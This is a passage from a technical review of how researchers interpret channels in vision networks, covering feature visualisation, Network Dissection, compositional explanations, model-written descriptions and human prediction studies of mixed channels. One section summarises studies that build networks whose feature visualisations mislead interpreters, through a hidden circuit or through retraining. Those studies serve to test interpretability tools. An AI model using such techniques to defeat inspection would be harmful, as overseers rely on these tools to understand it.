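
In the first two layers, the resulting images hardly differed. From the third layer on, they differed at first in rotation and colour, and in higher layers in the number and kind of objects. The method does not measure how many facets a channel has, because the user chooses the number of clusters in advance. A channel with one facet would still yield ten images, and a person would have to notice that they all show the same thing.

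The starting image can also influence the final one, so the method still depends partly on photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph of a fish on grass to excite the "fishing reel" unit, the procedure produced more fish instead of reels. In other cases the starting image had little effect. Averaged images of wild dogs, cows and giraffes turned into ostriches when the target was the "ostrich" unit.

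### The channel for cats and cars

Channel 4e:55 is unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesised images for it with the diversity term and obtained cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that the cat faces, cat legs and car fronts that excite it do not share some subtle property, because the synthesised images show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

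The channel could be responding to a property that cats and cars share. A car seen from the front has two bright round headlights on either side of a grille, much as a cat has two eyes on either side of a nose. If this arrangement were all that excited the channel, gradient ascent could draw only two bright spots. The diversity term would vary whatever surrounded the spots, but nothing would favour whiskers in one image and glossy paint in another. These details are therefore evidence for a mixture. So are the legs, which have nothing like a pair of eyes.

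A mixture is the likelier explanation, but synthesis alone does not rule out a common cue. A viewer easily recognises a cat or a car but may miss what the two images share, as with photographs. Whiskers, strands of fur and the bars of a grille are all sets of fine parallel lines. The diversity term can also add details that the channel does not need. A direct test would be to show the network headlight-like spots or parallel lines on a plain background, and then cats and cars with those parts covered. Neither paper includes such a test of 4e:55.

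Nguyen and colleagues found a case that looks more like a hidden cue. The photographs that excited one unit in the sixth layer of their network showed turtles, scuba divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. Gradient ascent produced much the same picture, resembling a turtle with goggles, whichever group they started from. They considered that the unit might respond to "something underwater", to a round outline like that of goggles, or to a true mixture. Neither the deconvnet nor layer-wise relevance propagation, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a response, showed which explanation was right. The repeated picture doesn't either, because it could reflect a common cue or just a peak in the unit's response so dominant that the search reaches it from almost anywhere.

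There is less evidence for another often-mentioned mixed channel, unit 233 in the layer inception5a. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) say it seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". They offer it as an illustration and note that researchers usually find such units by seeing distinct groups among the top images. A wet nose and a metal pole can both have bright highlights, so a common cue is possible here too. They used a later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, a rescaling step absent from the original, so the unit has no direct counterpart in the network that contains 4e:55.

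### Seven tests for a claim about a channel

Olah and colleagues set a higher standard of proof for another group of InceptionV1 channels, which they call curve detectors because each responds to curves at a particular angle. They applied seven tests, which they also recommend for other features. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each test could contribute for 4e:55.

| Test | Result for curve detectors | Possible use for 4e:55 |
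|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The synthesised images show curves | Shows patterns that raise the response |
| Dataset examples | The strongest images show curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones less perfect curves or other angles | Shows whether photographs fall into the same groups |
| Synthetic examples | The channels respond to artificial curves near the expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Could present a suspected common cue without a cat or a car |
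| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one detector stops responding and the next one starts | Little, since it requires a family of related channels |
| Implementation | The weights from the layer below amount to a method of finding curves | Could show whether cats and cars excite the channel through separate inputs |
| Use | Later channels for circles and spirals draw on the detectors | Could show what later layers take the response to mean |
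| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand reproduce much of the behaviour | Would test a complete account of the mixture |

For 4e:55, the 2017 and 2020 papers report only the first two tests. Olah and colleagues consider agreement between them strong evidence, since the first shows a cause of the channel's response and the second can reveal other kinds of image that excite it. But for a mixed channel, the tests with artificial images and with the weights would be the most informative, because they could show whether the channel responds to a mixture or to a common cue.

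Even after all seven tests, Olah and colleagues accept that a curve detector might also respond to something else that is rare or excites it weakly. They also found many small weights whose role they did not understand.

### Scenery in synthesised images

Background is a particular problem for methods that use real images to make the results easier to recognise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, rather than maximising the response. For a hidden channel, the references are the image patches that activate it most strongly.

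Their pictures of whole classes are much easier to identify. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 21.3% of images made with the 2017 method. CLIP classified 66.6% of them correctly, compared with 6.7% of the 2017-method images and 69.1% of real photographs.

If the top patches for a beak detector contain grass, an image synthesised to match their activations would show grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the channel's response. In one example, the target neuron in ResNet-50 responds to ears. An earlier channel was highly active on the background, but the estimate showed that this activity did not matter to the target, so the weighting kept it from influencing the image.

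They write that older methods also produce irrelevant background because nothing discourages it. Their example compares two versions of their own method, so it does not demonstrate this. Gradient ascent from noise does not match the image to photographs, so grass should appear only if some aspect of it raises the response. Grass in such an image would therefore be stronger evidence of a background-tracking map than grass in an image matched to photographs.

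The matching has another drawback for a mixed channel, because Görgün and colleagues average the activations of the reference images into one prototype. If half the images show cats and half show cars, the prototype could be a blend that matches neither.

### How synthesised images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the synthesised image for a unit can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They gave InceptionV1 a small extra circuit containing a classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the activation of one unit, such as one for feathers, when the input is a photograph, and that of another, such as one for doughnuts, when the input is synthetic. The circuit's output therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces an image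 of a doughnut.

They then did this for every unit in the last layer, shuffling all the visualisations. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a hidden layer of ResNet-50, they made the images for all 512 units nearly identical with no loss of accuracy. This second method relied on synthetic images producing much higher activations than photographs do. The added units stayed inactive until the activation exceeded the highest a photograph had produced.

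These networks were built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised images for its output units and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 the value for photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. An image synthesised for "cat" can therefore strongly activate the cat output largely without the intermediate activations that a photograph of a cat produces.

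They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for output units. They did not test images synthesised for hidden channels such as 4e:55, which have fewer layers beneath them, so it is unknown how far the result applies to those channels.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. Call this information $\Phi(f)$, and let $D$ be any rule for predicting the unit's other activations from it. For every unit $f$ there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same $\Phi$ for which

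$$\sup_x\,\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Always guessing the midpoint does no worse than this. The result holds even if one knows that the function is a trained neural network. However, it concerns guarantees, so a rule that is badly wrong on a single input fails the standard. It takes experiments to find out whether people can predict activations from synthesised images in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

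A network can produce deceptive visualisations without any added parts. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) retrained existing weights so that gradient ascent from noise leads towards an image they chose. They made the visualisation of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The photographs that activated the unit most still mostly matched its label, so comparing them with the synthesised image exposed the change.

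Mixed channels may be especially prone to misleading images, even without tampering. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesised images for channels in Stable Diffusion, and most showed no recognisable objects matching the channels' top images. Two channels that normally stay below 5 and 3.5 reached activations of 14.3 and 11.7. The paper concludes that the search found adversarial peaks of polysemantic channels. One of these channels responded to a mix of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, and its top images were all of animals, so it might equally count as a multifaceted channel for animal parts.

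*SALVE* (2025) and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) apply gradient ascent to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of to single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. These features may be less mixed than channels, but the images are still made by maximising a response and can mislead in the same ways.

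### How much of InceptionV1 researchers understood in 2020

In the 2020 talk, Olah said that the group had analysed thousands of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons (meaning channels here) and understood about 3,000 "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 channels, about 850 of the 3,000 are there. The other 2,150 or so would be just under a quarter of the channels in the later layers, which contain 4e:55 and most of the puzzling cases.

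The talk gives no criterion for understanding a channel quite well, and few channels can have gone through all seven tests. The other 7,000 are not necessarily polysemantic, since many may have received little attention. Olah listed as open questions how common polysemantic neurons are and whether researchers can detect them without inspecting each one by hand.

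## Counting mixed maps with labelled images

To measure how common mixed channels are, researchers use a program to check thousands of channels against photographs in which people have labelled what each pixel shows. The program compares the places where a channel responds strongly with the places labelled "grass", "dog" or "car", and reports the best match. Two studies built on this comparison, using the same network design. One found that 31% of channels were mixed, and the other found about 85%, mostly because it also examined weak responses. In both studies, people still had to decide which concepts belong together.

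### How Network Dissection labels a channel

Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the comparison in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged five labelled datasets into one called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), which has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
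| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some words occur in more than one. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, and the others apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each channel $k$, the method works as follows:

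1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the label masks, filling in the values between grid points by blending their neighbours.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These pixels form the channel's mask, $M_k$.
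5. For each concept $c$, compare this mask with the pixels that have the label, $L_c$, by computing the intersection over union (IoU) across all images $x$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Keep the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for that concept.

The sums in step 5 leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category.

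For a map of 13 by 13 positions and 50,000 images, the top 0.5% would include about 42,000 activations, a much broader sample than nine patches. The method also has no reverse pass, so the doubts about the deconvnet do not apply to it.

Pixel labels are especially useful for detecting background, because a mask that lies mostly on a lawn is evidence that the feature map tracks the lawn rather than the dog standing on it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an activation over the grass can still depend on a dog elsewhere in its receptive field. The labels also can't show whether the map responds to grass itself or to its colour or texture.

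### How many channels people could interpret

Bau and colleagues report counts for each layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They count channels that human raters found interpretable, not those that passed the 0.04 cut-off. The raters saw 15 images per channel, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the same method, breaks the counts down by category. The last column shows how often raters accepted the automatic label for an interpretable channel.

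| Layer | Interpretable channels | Objects | Textures | Colours | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 2 | 19 | 36 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 22 | 53 | 45 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 109 | 64 | 44 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 127 | 72 | 19 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 114 | 23 | 12 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, raters accepted the automatic labels for about 138 channels, or 54% of the layer. They accepted descriptions written by people for 91% of the interpretable channels, so the automatic labels were clearly worse. In some cases, people and the program disagreed about what the images had in common. For example, the program chose "chequered" for images in which people saw windows, and "crosswalk" for images in which they saw horizontal lines.

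The 62 fifth-layer channels that raters could not interpret may be mixed, or they may follow something that nobody noticed.

The table does not show how many channels follow scenery, because "grass" counts as an object in this scheme. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites Bau and colleagues for units that respond to wheels and grass, but neither 2017 paper discusses a grass detector in its text. The longer paper describes a detector for snowy mountains, which appeared early in training, and two channels that first matched "road" and later matched "car" and "airplane". These channels may have switched from the scenery to the object, or they may have responded to both throughout while the best-scoring label changed.

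Two channels in layer 4e of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) look more like the channel for cats and cars. One responds to horses and dogs, and the other to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues call these generalisations of a concept, so they evidently saw something that each pair shares. They trained this network on scenes, so its channels do not correspond to those of the network containing 4e:55.

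### What a passing score can hide

Suppose a channel's mask in one scene covers 400 pixels, of which 380 lie on grass, and the scene has 6,000 grass pixels. The intersection is 380 pixels and the union is 400 + 6,000 − 380 = 6,020, so the score is 380/6,020 = 0.063. The channel passes as a grass detector, although its mask, which is 95% grass, covers only about 6% of the grass in the scene.

The cut-off has to be low because the masks are so small. A mask of 0.5% of all pixels can only ever cover a small part of something extensive. If a concept covers a share $p$ of the pixels, the score can be at most about

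$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max}\approx\frac{\min(p,\;0.005)}{\max(p,\;0.005)}$$

A concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels therefore cannot reach 0.04, even if the entire mask lies on it. The eleven colours together cover every pixel, so an average colour covers 9% and can score at most about 0.055. Very widespread scenery is limited in the same way, so a channel that follows it might not count as a detector.

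A larger mask raises this limit, which helps explain why the program assigned more channels to colours, textures and large regions when Zhou and colleagues tried looser thresholds in the longer paper. For instance, one channel matched paintings and another matched horses at the usual threshold, but both matched "brown" at a looser one.

A low cut-off can also hide a mixture. The next table shows how much of a 400-pixel mask must lie on grass for the channel to pass.

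| Grass pixels in the scene | Mask pixels that must lie on grass | Share of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 247 | 62% |
| 3,000 | 131 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 62 | 16% |

In the last case, 338 of the 400 pixels could lie on other things and the channel would still count as a grass detector, as long as no other concept scored higher. That could easily happen if those pixels were spread over several things or over something that Broden has no label for.

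Measurements on a real network suggest that labels often fit this loosely. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) applied Network Dissection to the last layer of ResNet-18. On average, only 14% of a channel's mask lay on the concept the method chose. Some of the other 86% may have been on related concepts, and the layer's grid is so coarse that enlarged masks spill over the edges of objects. Still, a label with so little overlap describes only a small part of even a channel's strongest responses.

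Freiesleben argues on similar grounds that the evidence for concepts in individual units is weak, because units often respond only loosely to the concepts they supposedly represent. He also requires that removing the unit impair the network's use of the concept, which an IoU score cannot test.

Keeping only the best label hides mixtures even when the overlap is good. For example, a channel's mask might have 200 pixels on grass and 200 on cars, in images with 3,000 pixels of each. Both concepts score 200/3,200 = 0.0625 and pass, but the method reports only one. A count of detectors would therefore include this channel as an ordinary detector.

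The vocabulary is another limit. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a channel for the corner of a room, which would match no label in Broden. A channel for one kind of chair leg might also fail to match, because its mask would cover too little of the area labelled "chair". The program could therefore count monosemantic channels as uninterpretable.

Bau and colleagues note that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to counting how many channels have one meaning. In such comparisons, networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than those trained on objects, and single channels matched far more concepts than random mixtures of channels.

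### Formulas built from several concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let a channel's description combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The operators act on the label masks, so "grass OR car" covers every pixel with either label, "bed AND bedroom" covers beds in bedrooms, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water that isn't blue.

With more than a thousand concepts, there are far too many formulas to try, so the search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It repeats the last two steps until the formulas contain ten concepts.

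Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. The best single label for one channel was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A longer formula that included volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The channel evidently responds to sports grounds in general, which no single label covered.

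The score is less useful for recognising a mixture. For the imaginary channel above, "grass OR car" scores 400/6,000 = 0.067, barely more than the 0.0625 for either concept alone. The second concept adds 200 pixels to the intersection, but it also adds thousands of pixels outside the mask to the union.

Mu and Andreas therefore inspected the formulas and images of 128 randomly chosen channels themselves.

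| What the formula combines | Channels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related meanings | 50 | Kinds of tower |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated meanings | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
| One concept with exceptions | 10 | Water or rivers that are not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | Gyms and windmills |

They called the last group polysemantic, and it made up 31% of the sample. With a sample of this size, the share for the whole layer could plausibly be from 23% to 39%, even if every judgement was right.

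Two of the channels involve grass. Mu and Andreas describe one of them, unit 2, as responding to "islands/grass/water" and count it as coherent. Its best single label is "sea", with a score of 0.063, and its longest formula adds marshes, lakes, bogs and golf courses and excludes trees. Golf courses and oceans are both open, flat scenery, though someone who saw only the channel's top images might think them unrelated. The channel is a good candidate for a background-tracking map, but its network classifies scenes rather than objects.

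Unit 9, which they describe as "grass/balls/other", is in the polysemantic group. Its best single label is "grass", but the score of 0.037 is just below the usual cut-off, so Network Dissection would not count it as a grass detector. With three concepts, the best formula is "ball pit OR plaything OR kindergarten classroom", which scores 0.050 and does not include grass. The concepts can thus change completely as the formula grows, and a single formula may omit half of a mixture.

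The line between coherent and mixed channels was also hard to draw. Mu and Andreas interpret unit 14 as detecting horizontal lines, since its formula includes boxing rings, fences and bleachers. They count unit 21, which responds to bookcases, fire stations and garage doors, as polysemantic. But bookshelves and many garage doors also consist of stacked horizontal bands. Another judge might have decided that both channels detect the same kind of pattern, which would have lowered the count of 40.

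They tested one suspected mixture by changing an image. A channel that contributes to the label "clean room" also appeared to respond to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed to "clean room". Three other networks did not make this mistake, which suggests that the combination was specific to this network. The test supports the formula, but it measured the whole network's prediction, and the igloo could also have affected other channels.

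### Why longer formulas always score higher

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, point out that the search and the evaluation use the same score. This gives longer formulas a built-in advantage, because the search can only keep or improve on the best short one. In the four networks they tested, three-concept formulas scored higher than single labels for at least 99.8% of channels.

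They propose a different measure, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing the described thing in which the channel's mask overlaps that thing at all. By this measure, the single label was better for 56% of the channels in ResNet-18 and 38% in AlexNet.

Detection accuracy can also miss mixed channels, because it ignores the parts of the mask that lie outside the labelled concept. A channel that responded to every lawn and every car would have perfect detection accuracy for "grass". Even when the measure shows that a long formula adds little, the short one may leave out some of what the channel responds to.

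### From 31% to about 85%

Both Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe only the strongest 0.5% of a channel's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to all of a channel's non-zero activations. They clustered these into five ranges and searched for the best formula of three concepts in each range. This was practical because they cut the search time from more than an hour per channel to less than two minutes.

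La Rosa and colleagues again used ResNet-18 and inspected 128 random channels. This time, they counted a channel as free of mixing only if the formulas for all five ranges were related. About 15% of channels met this standard. In one that did not, different ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. They caution that the judgement is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

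The two figures measure different things. Mu and Andreas asked whether a channel's strongest responses have a common theme, while La Rosa and colleagues asked whether all its responses do. The second standard is much harder to meet. If each of five activation ranges had an independent 31% chance of containing something unrelated, then $1-0.69^5$, or 84%, of channels would fail it. The ranges of a real channel are not independent, and the formulas in the two studies differ in length, so the close match with 85% is a coincidence. The calculation still shows that the higher figure does not require more mixing at any one level of activation.

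Weak activations also may not reflect any concept. In the lowest range, 93% of channels had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37% in the second range and 1% in the third. La Rosa and colleagues found similar formulas when they ran the method on untrained networks, so the search seems to return them when activations don't follow any concept. If the inspectors had treated all of these formulas as unrelated concepts, at least 93% of channels would have failed, so they must have disregarded many of them.

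Even in the middle ranges, a change of theme may only mean that no perfect matches for the channel are left. But Oikarinen and Weng's measurements suggest that these weaker responses can still affect the classifier's output. The 31% figure is more relevant to naming what a channel detects best, and the 85% figure to predicting how it will respond to an ordinary photograph.

La Rosa and colleagues also report that a channel's weaker activations tend to lie on the surroundings of the object that excites it most. One channel, for instance, matches streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. A channel may therefore respond strongly to an object and weakly to the scenery around it, so whether it seems to track the background would depend on the activation threshold.

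### Descriptions written by language models

Language models that accept images can describe them in free text, so no fixed list of concepts is needed. Typically, a program collects a channel's top images and prompts the model to describe what they have in common. The model can make the same mistakes as a human viewer.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to describe neurons in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. For one neuron, the five photographs that activated it most all showed indoor scenes, and GPT-4o described the neuron as responding to "things related to indoor settings or rooms". Xu and colleagues then dimmed each patch of the photographs according to how little it activated the neuron, so that the active regions stood out. Given these dimmed photographs, GPT-4o changed its description to "things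 related to lamps".

This is the reverse of the grass case, because the photographs shared an obvious background but the neuron responded to an object. Lamps are usually indoors, so a shared background in the top images is weak evidence that a channel responds to that background.

The lamp neuron is a single example, and LLaVA is not an image classifier. Xu and colleagues also tested the descriptions more generally, using a segmentation model to mark the regions of new images that fitted each description and comparing those regions with the neuron's real activations. For 800 neurons that respond mainly to images, the average correlation was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from randomly chosen images instead of top images, the correlation was still 0.14. Convincing descriptions can evidently be poor predictors of where a neuron responds.

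The wording of the request also makes mixed neurons harder to identify. The instructions told GPT-4o that each neuron looks for "some particular thing" and asked for a one-sentence summary, which encourages it to name one theme even when there are two. GPT-4o also saw few images. If a second feature appears in one top image out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five images shows it. Xu and colleagues did find mixed neurons, including one that responds to people and to brackets, but they did so by looking through the top 50 images themselves.

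### Steering a feature on a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid top images altogether. They worked with two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, in which a vision network passes its output to a language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vision networks to obtain thousands of features, each of which is a direction in a layer. To describe a feature, they show the model a plain white image and add the feature's direction $w_i$ to the activations $z_j$ at every position $j$:

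$$z_j\leftarrow z_j+\alpha\,w_i$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added feature. The language model then describes the image. Since the image is blank, the description should depend on that feature and not on anything that accompanied it in photographs.

For example, from one feature's top images, the model produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The top images had led the model to describe the bird in the foreground and omit the branches behind it.

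To see how often this happens, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. For 125 of the 300 (42%) in InternVL3, steering produced a description of background while the top images produced a description of an animal. (They report the same count for Gemma 3, but print the percentage as 47.7%.) These top images had a coloured overlay showing where the feature was active. When the researchers instead hid the inactive regions completely, the number fell to 19 (6%), so this corrected most of the errors, as it had with the lamps.

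The 300 features were chosen for their disagreement, so 42% is not an estimate for all features. The result still shows that these networks have features for scenery, and that a describer who sees whole photographs often mistakes them for features of animals. It is unknown whether the same holds for single channels in a convolutional classifier. The method cannot test this directly, because a classifier such as AlexNet has no language model to describe what is in the image.

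For Gemma 3, steering did worse than top images with the overlay in one test of the descriptions. An image generator drew pictures from each description, and the researchers checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. Steering scored 0.68 and top images with the overlay scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering the model while showing it the top images scored highest, at 0.84, but brought back most of the confusion between animals and background. In InternVL3, this combined method still gave animal descriptions to 117 of the 300 features.

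Top images show what activates a feature, while steering shows how the rest of the model responds to it. The two may disagree for a mixed feature. The language model might mention only the stronger of two meanings, or describe a blend that no photograph contains. Ferrando and colleagues did not test steering on channels known to be mixed.

Some methods give one channel several descriptions. The clustered formulas provide up to five, one for each range of activation. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, so a channel could have a large weight for snow and a smaller one for dogs. Such a description can represent a mixture that a single label would hide, but a person must still judge whether the channel is polysemantic or multifaceted.

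## Tests with human viewers

Someone who knows what excites a channel should be able to predict how it will respond to new images. Since 2020, researchers have shown people the images that most excite a channel and asked them to make such predictions. People do well when the new images excite the channel very strongly or very weakly, but much worse when the responses are less extreme. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the viewer has identified the right feature, because different ideas about a channel can lead to the same prediction.

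### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies use. A viewer sees nine reference images that strongly excite one channel and nine that excite it very little. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the viewer picks the one that excites the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Lay participants were told only that the reference images were a computer program's "favourite" and "non-favourite" images.

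The channels came from InceptionV1. Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by a channel's average activation over all positions and took the strongly activating test photograph from around 100th place. They showed whole photographs, not crops. For a map that responds to grass, ranking by average activation favours pictures with a lot of grass, so the theme may be easier to notice than in the patches of Zeiler and Fergus.

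In one experiment, ten people familiar with image classifiers judged 45 channels. In another, 23 people, ten of them experts, judged 80 channels. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised to excite the channel, but the two test images were always photographs.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
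| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment, one strong image only | 73% | 64% |

Participants in the first experiment scored close to chance when they had no reference images. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

The difficult channels tended to have varied reference images or features that matched no human concept. But participants also succeeded on some puzzling channels. Borowski and colleagues write that they were "often surprised" by these correct choices and could not explain them.

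### Covering part of an image

The two test photographs usually differ in many ways, so a viewer can choose correctly without knowing which part of the image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore used two copies of the same photograph. They placed a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels where it reduced the channel's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Viewers had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

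Five groups of 50 online participants saw different reference images. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthesised images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Synthesised images therefore gave no clear advantage over the other kinds, although Olah and colleagues' argument that they isolate what causes a response would suggest one on this task.

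Simple rules did almost as well as the participants. Choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area. Someone who assumes that channels respond to objects will therefore often be right, but this assumption would fail for a background-tracking map.

Background-tracking maps would also be hard to test this way. As in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion check, one square cannot hide most of a lawn, so the two copies of the image may activate the map almost equally. Participants generally did worse when the difference in activation was small.

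### Nine networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again had viewers choose between two different photographs, this time to test nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. Two were vision transformers, whose units are not convolutional channels.

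More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and neither more parameters nor more training data made networks easier to interpret. Photographs were again better references than synthesised images in all seven networks where the study compared them.

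In most networks, accuracy was not strongly related to layer depth. The exceptions were the two networks trained on images with captions, in which later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. Units in the same network differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret, but neither the sparseness of a unit's activations nor their local contrast predicted which units would be easy.

The 80% figure applies only to test photographs from the extremes of a unit's activations. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with captions, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile and the corresponding low percentiles. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and was lower still at the 95th and 85th. With synthesised references, it was already close to chance at the 99th. Units that viewers found easy at the extremes were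 not necessarily easy with less extreme photographs. Viewers had trouble even with fairly strong responses, since an image at the 99th percentile excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do.

They considered whether the harder test was unfair because moderate activations might come from a different kind of image than the strongest ones. They argued against this because the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units each formed a single smooth peak. But a single peak doesn't rule out a mixture, since a channel that responded to both cats and cars over overlapping ranges of activation could also produce one. The clustered formulas of La Rosa and colleagues also often changed theme from one activation range to the next. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from mixed channels, from weaker examples of a single feature, or from both.

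### What a correct choice proves

Suppose all nine strong reference images for a map contain lawns, and the weak ones show rooms. One test photograph shows a cow in a meadow, and the other shows a bathroom. A viewer will pick the cow whether they think the map responds to grass, green, outdoor scenes or animals, so the choice cannot show which idea is right.

Viewers can choose the correct test photograph without learning anything from the strong images, by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weak images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the weak images but replaced the nine strong reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry little information about what excites it. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, when guessing would have given 50%.

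This also affects comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%. But ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own baseline, while ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its own.

Mixed channels can also receive high scores. A viewer doesn't need to find one theme behind all nine strong images, because it is enough to match the test photograph to one of them. Imagine a channel that responds equally often to several unrelated things, and a viewer who always chooses correctly if at least one reference image shows the same thing as the strong test photograph, and guesses otherwise. With $k$ themes, the expected accuracy is

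$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\Big)^{9}$$

| Unrelated themes | Chance that no reference image shows the right theme | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 13% | 93% |
| 10 | 39% | 81% |
| 20 | 63% | 68% |

Real viewers make mistakes even when a match is available, so these numbers are upper estimates. Even so, a channel for cats and cars could score almost as high as a channel for cats alone. An average of 80% is therefore weak evidence of how many channels are monosemantic.

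### Replacing the viewers with a similarity measure

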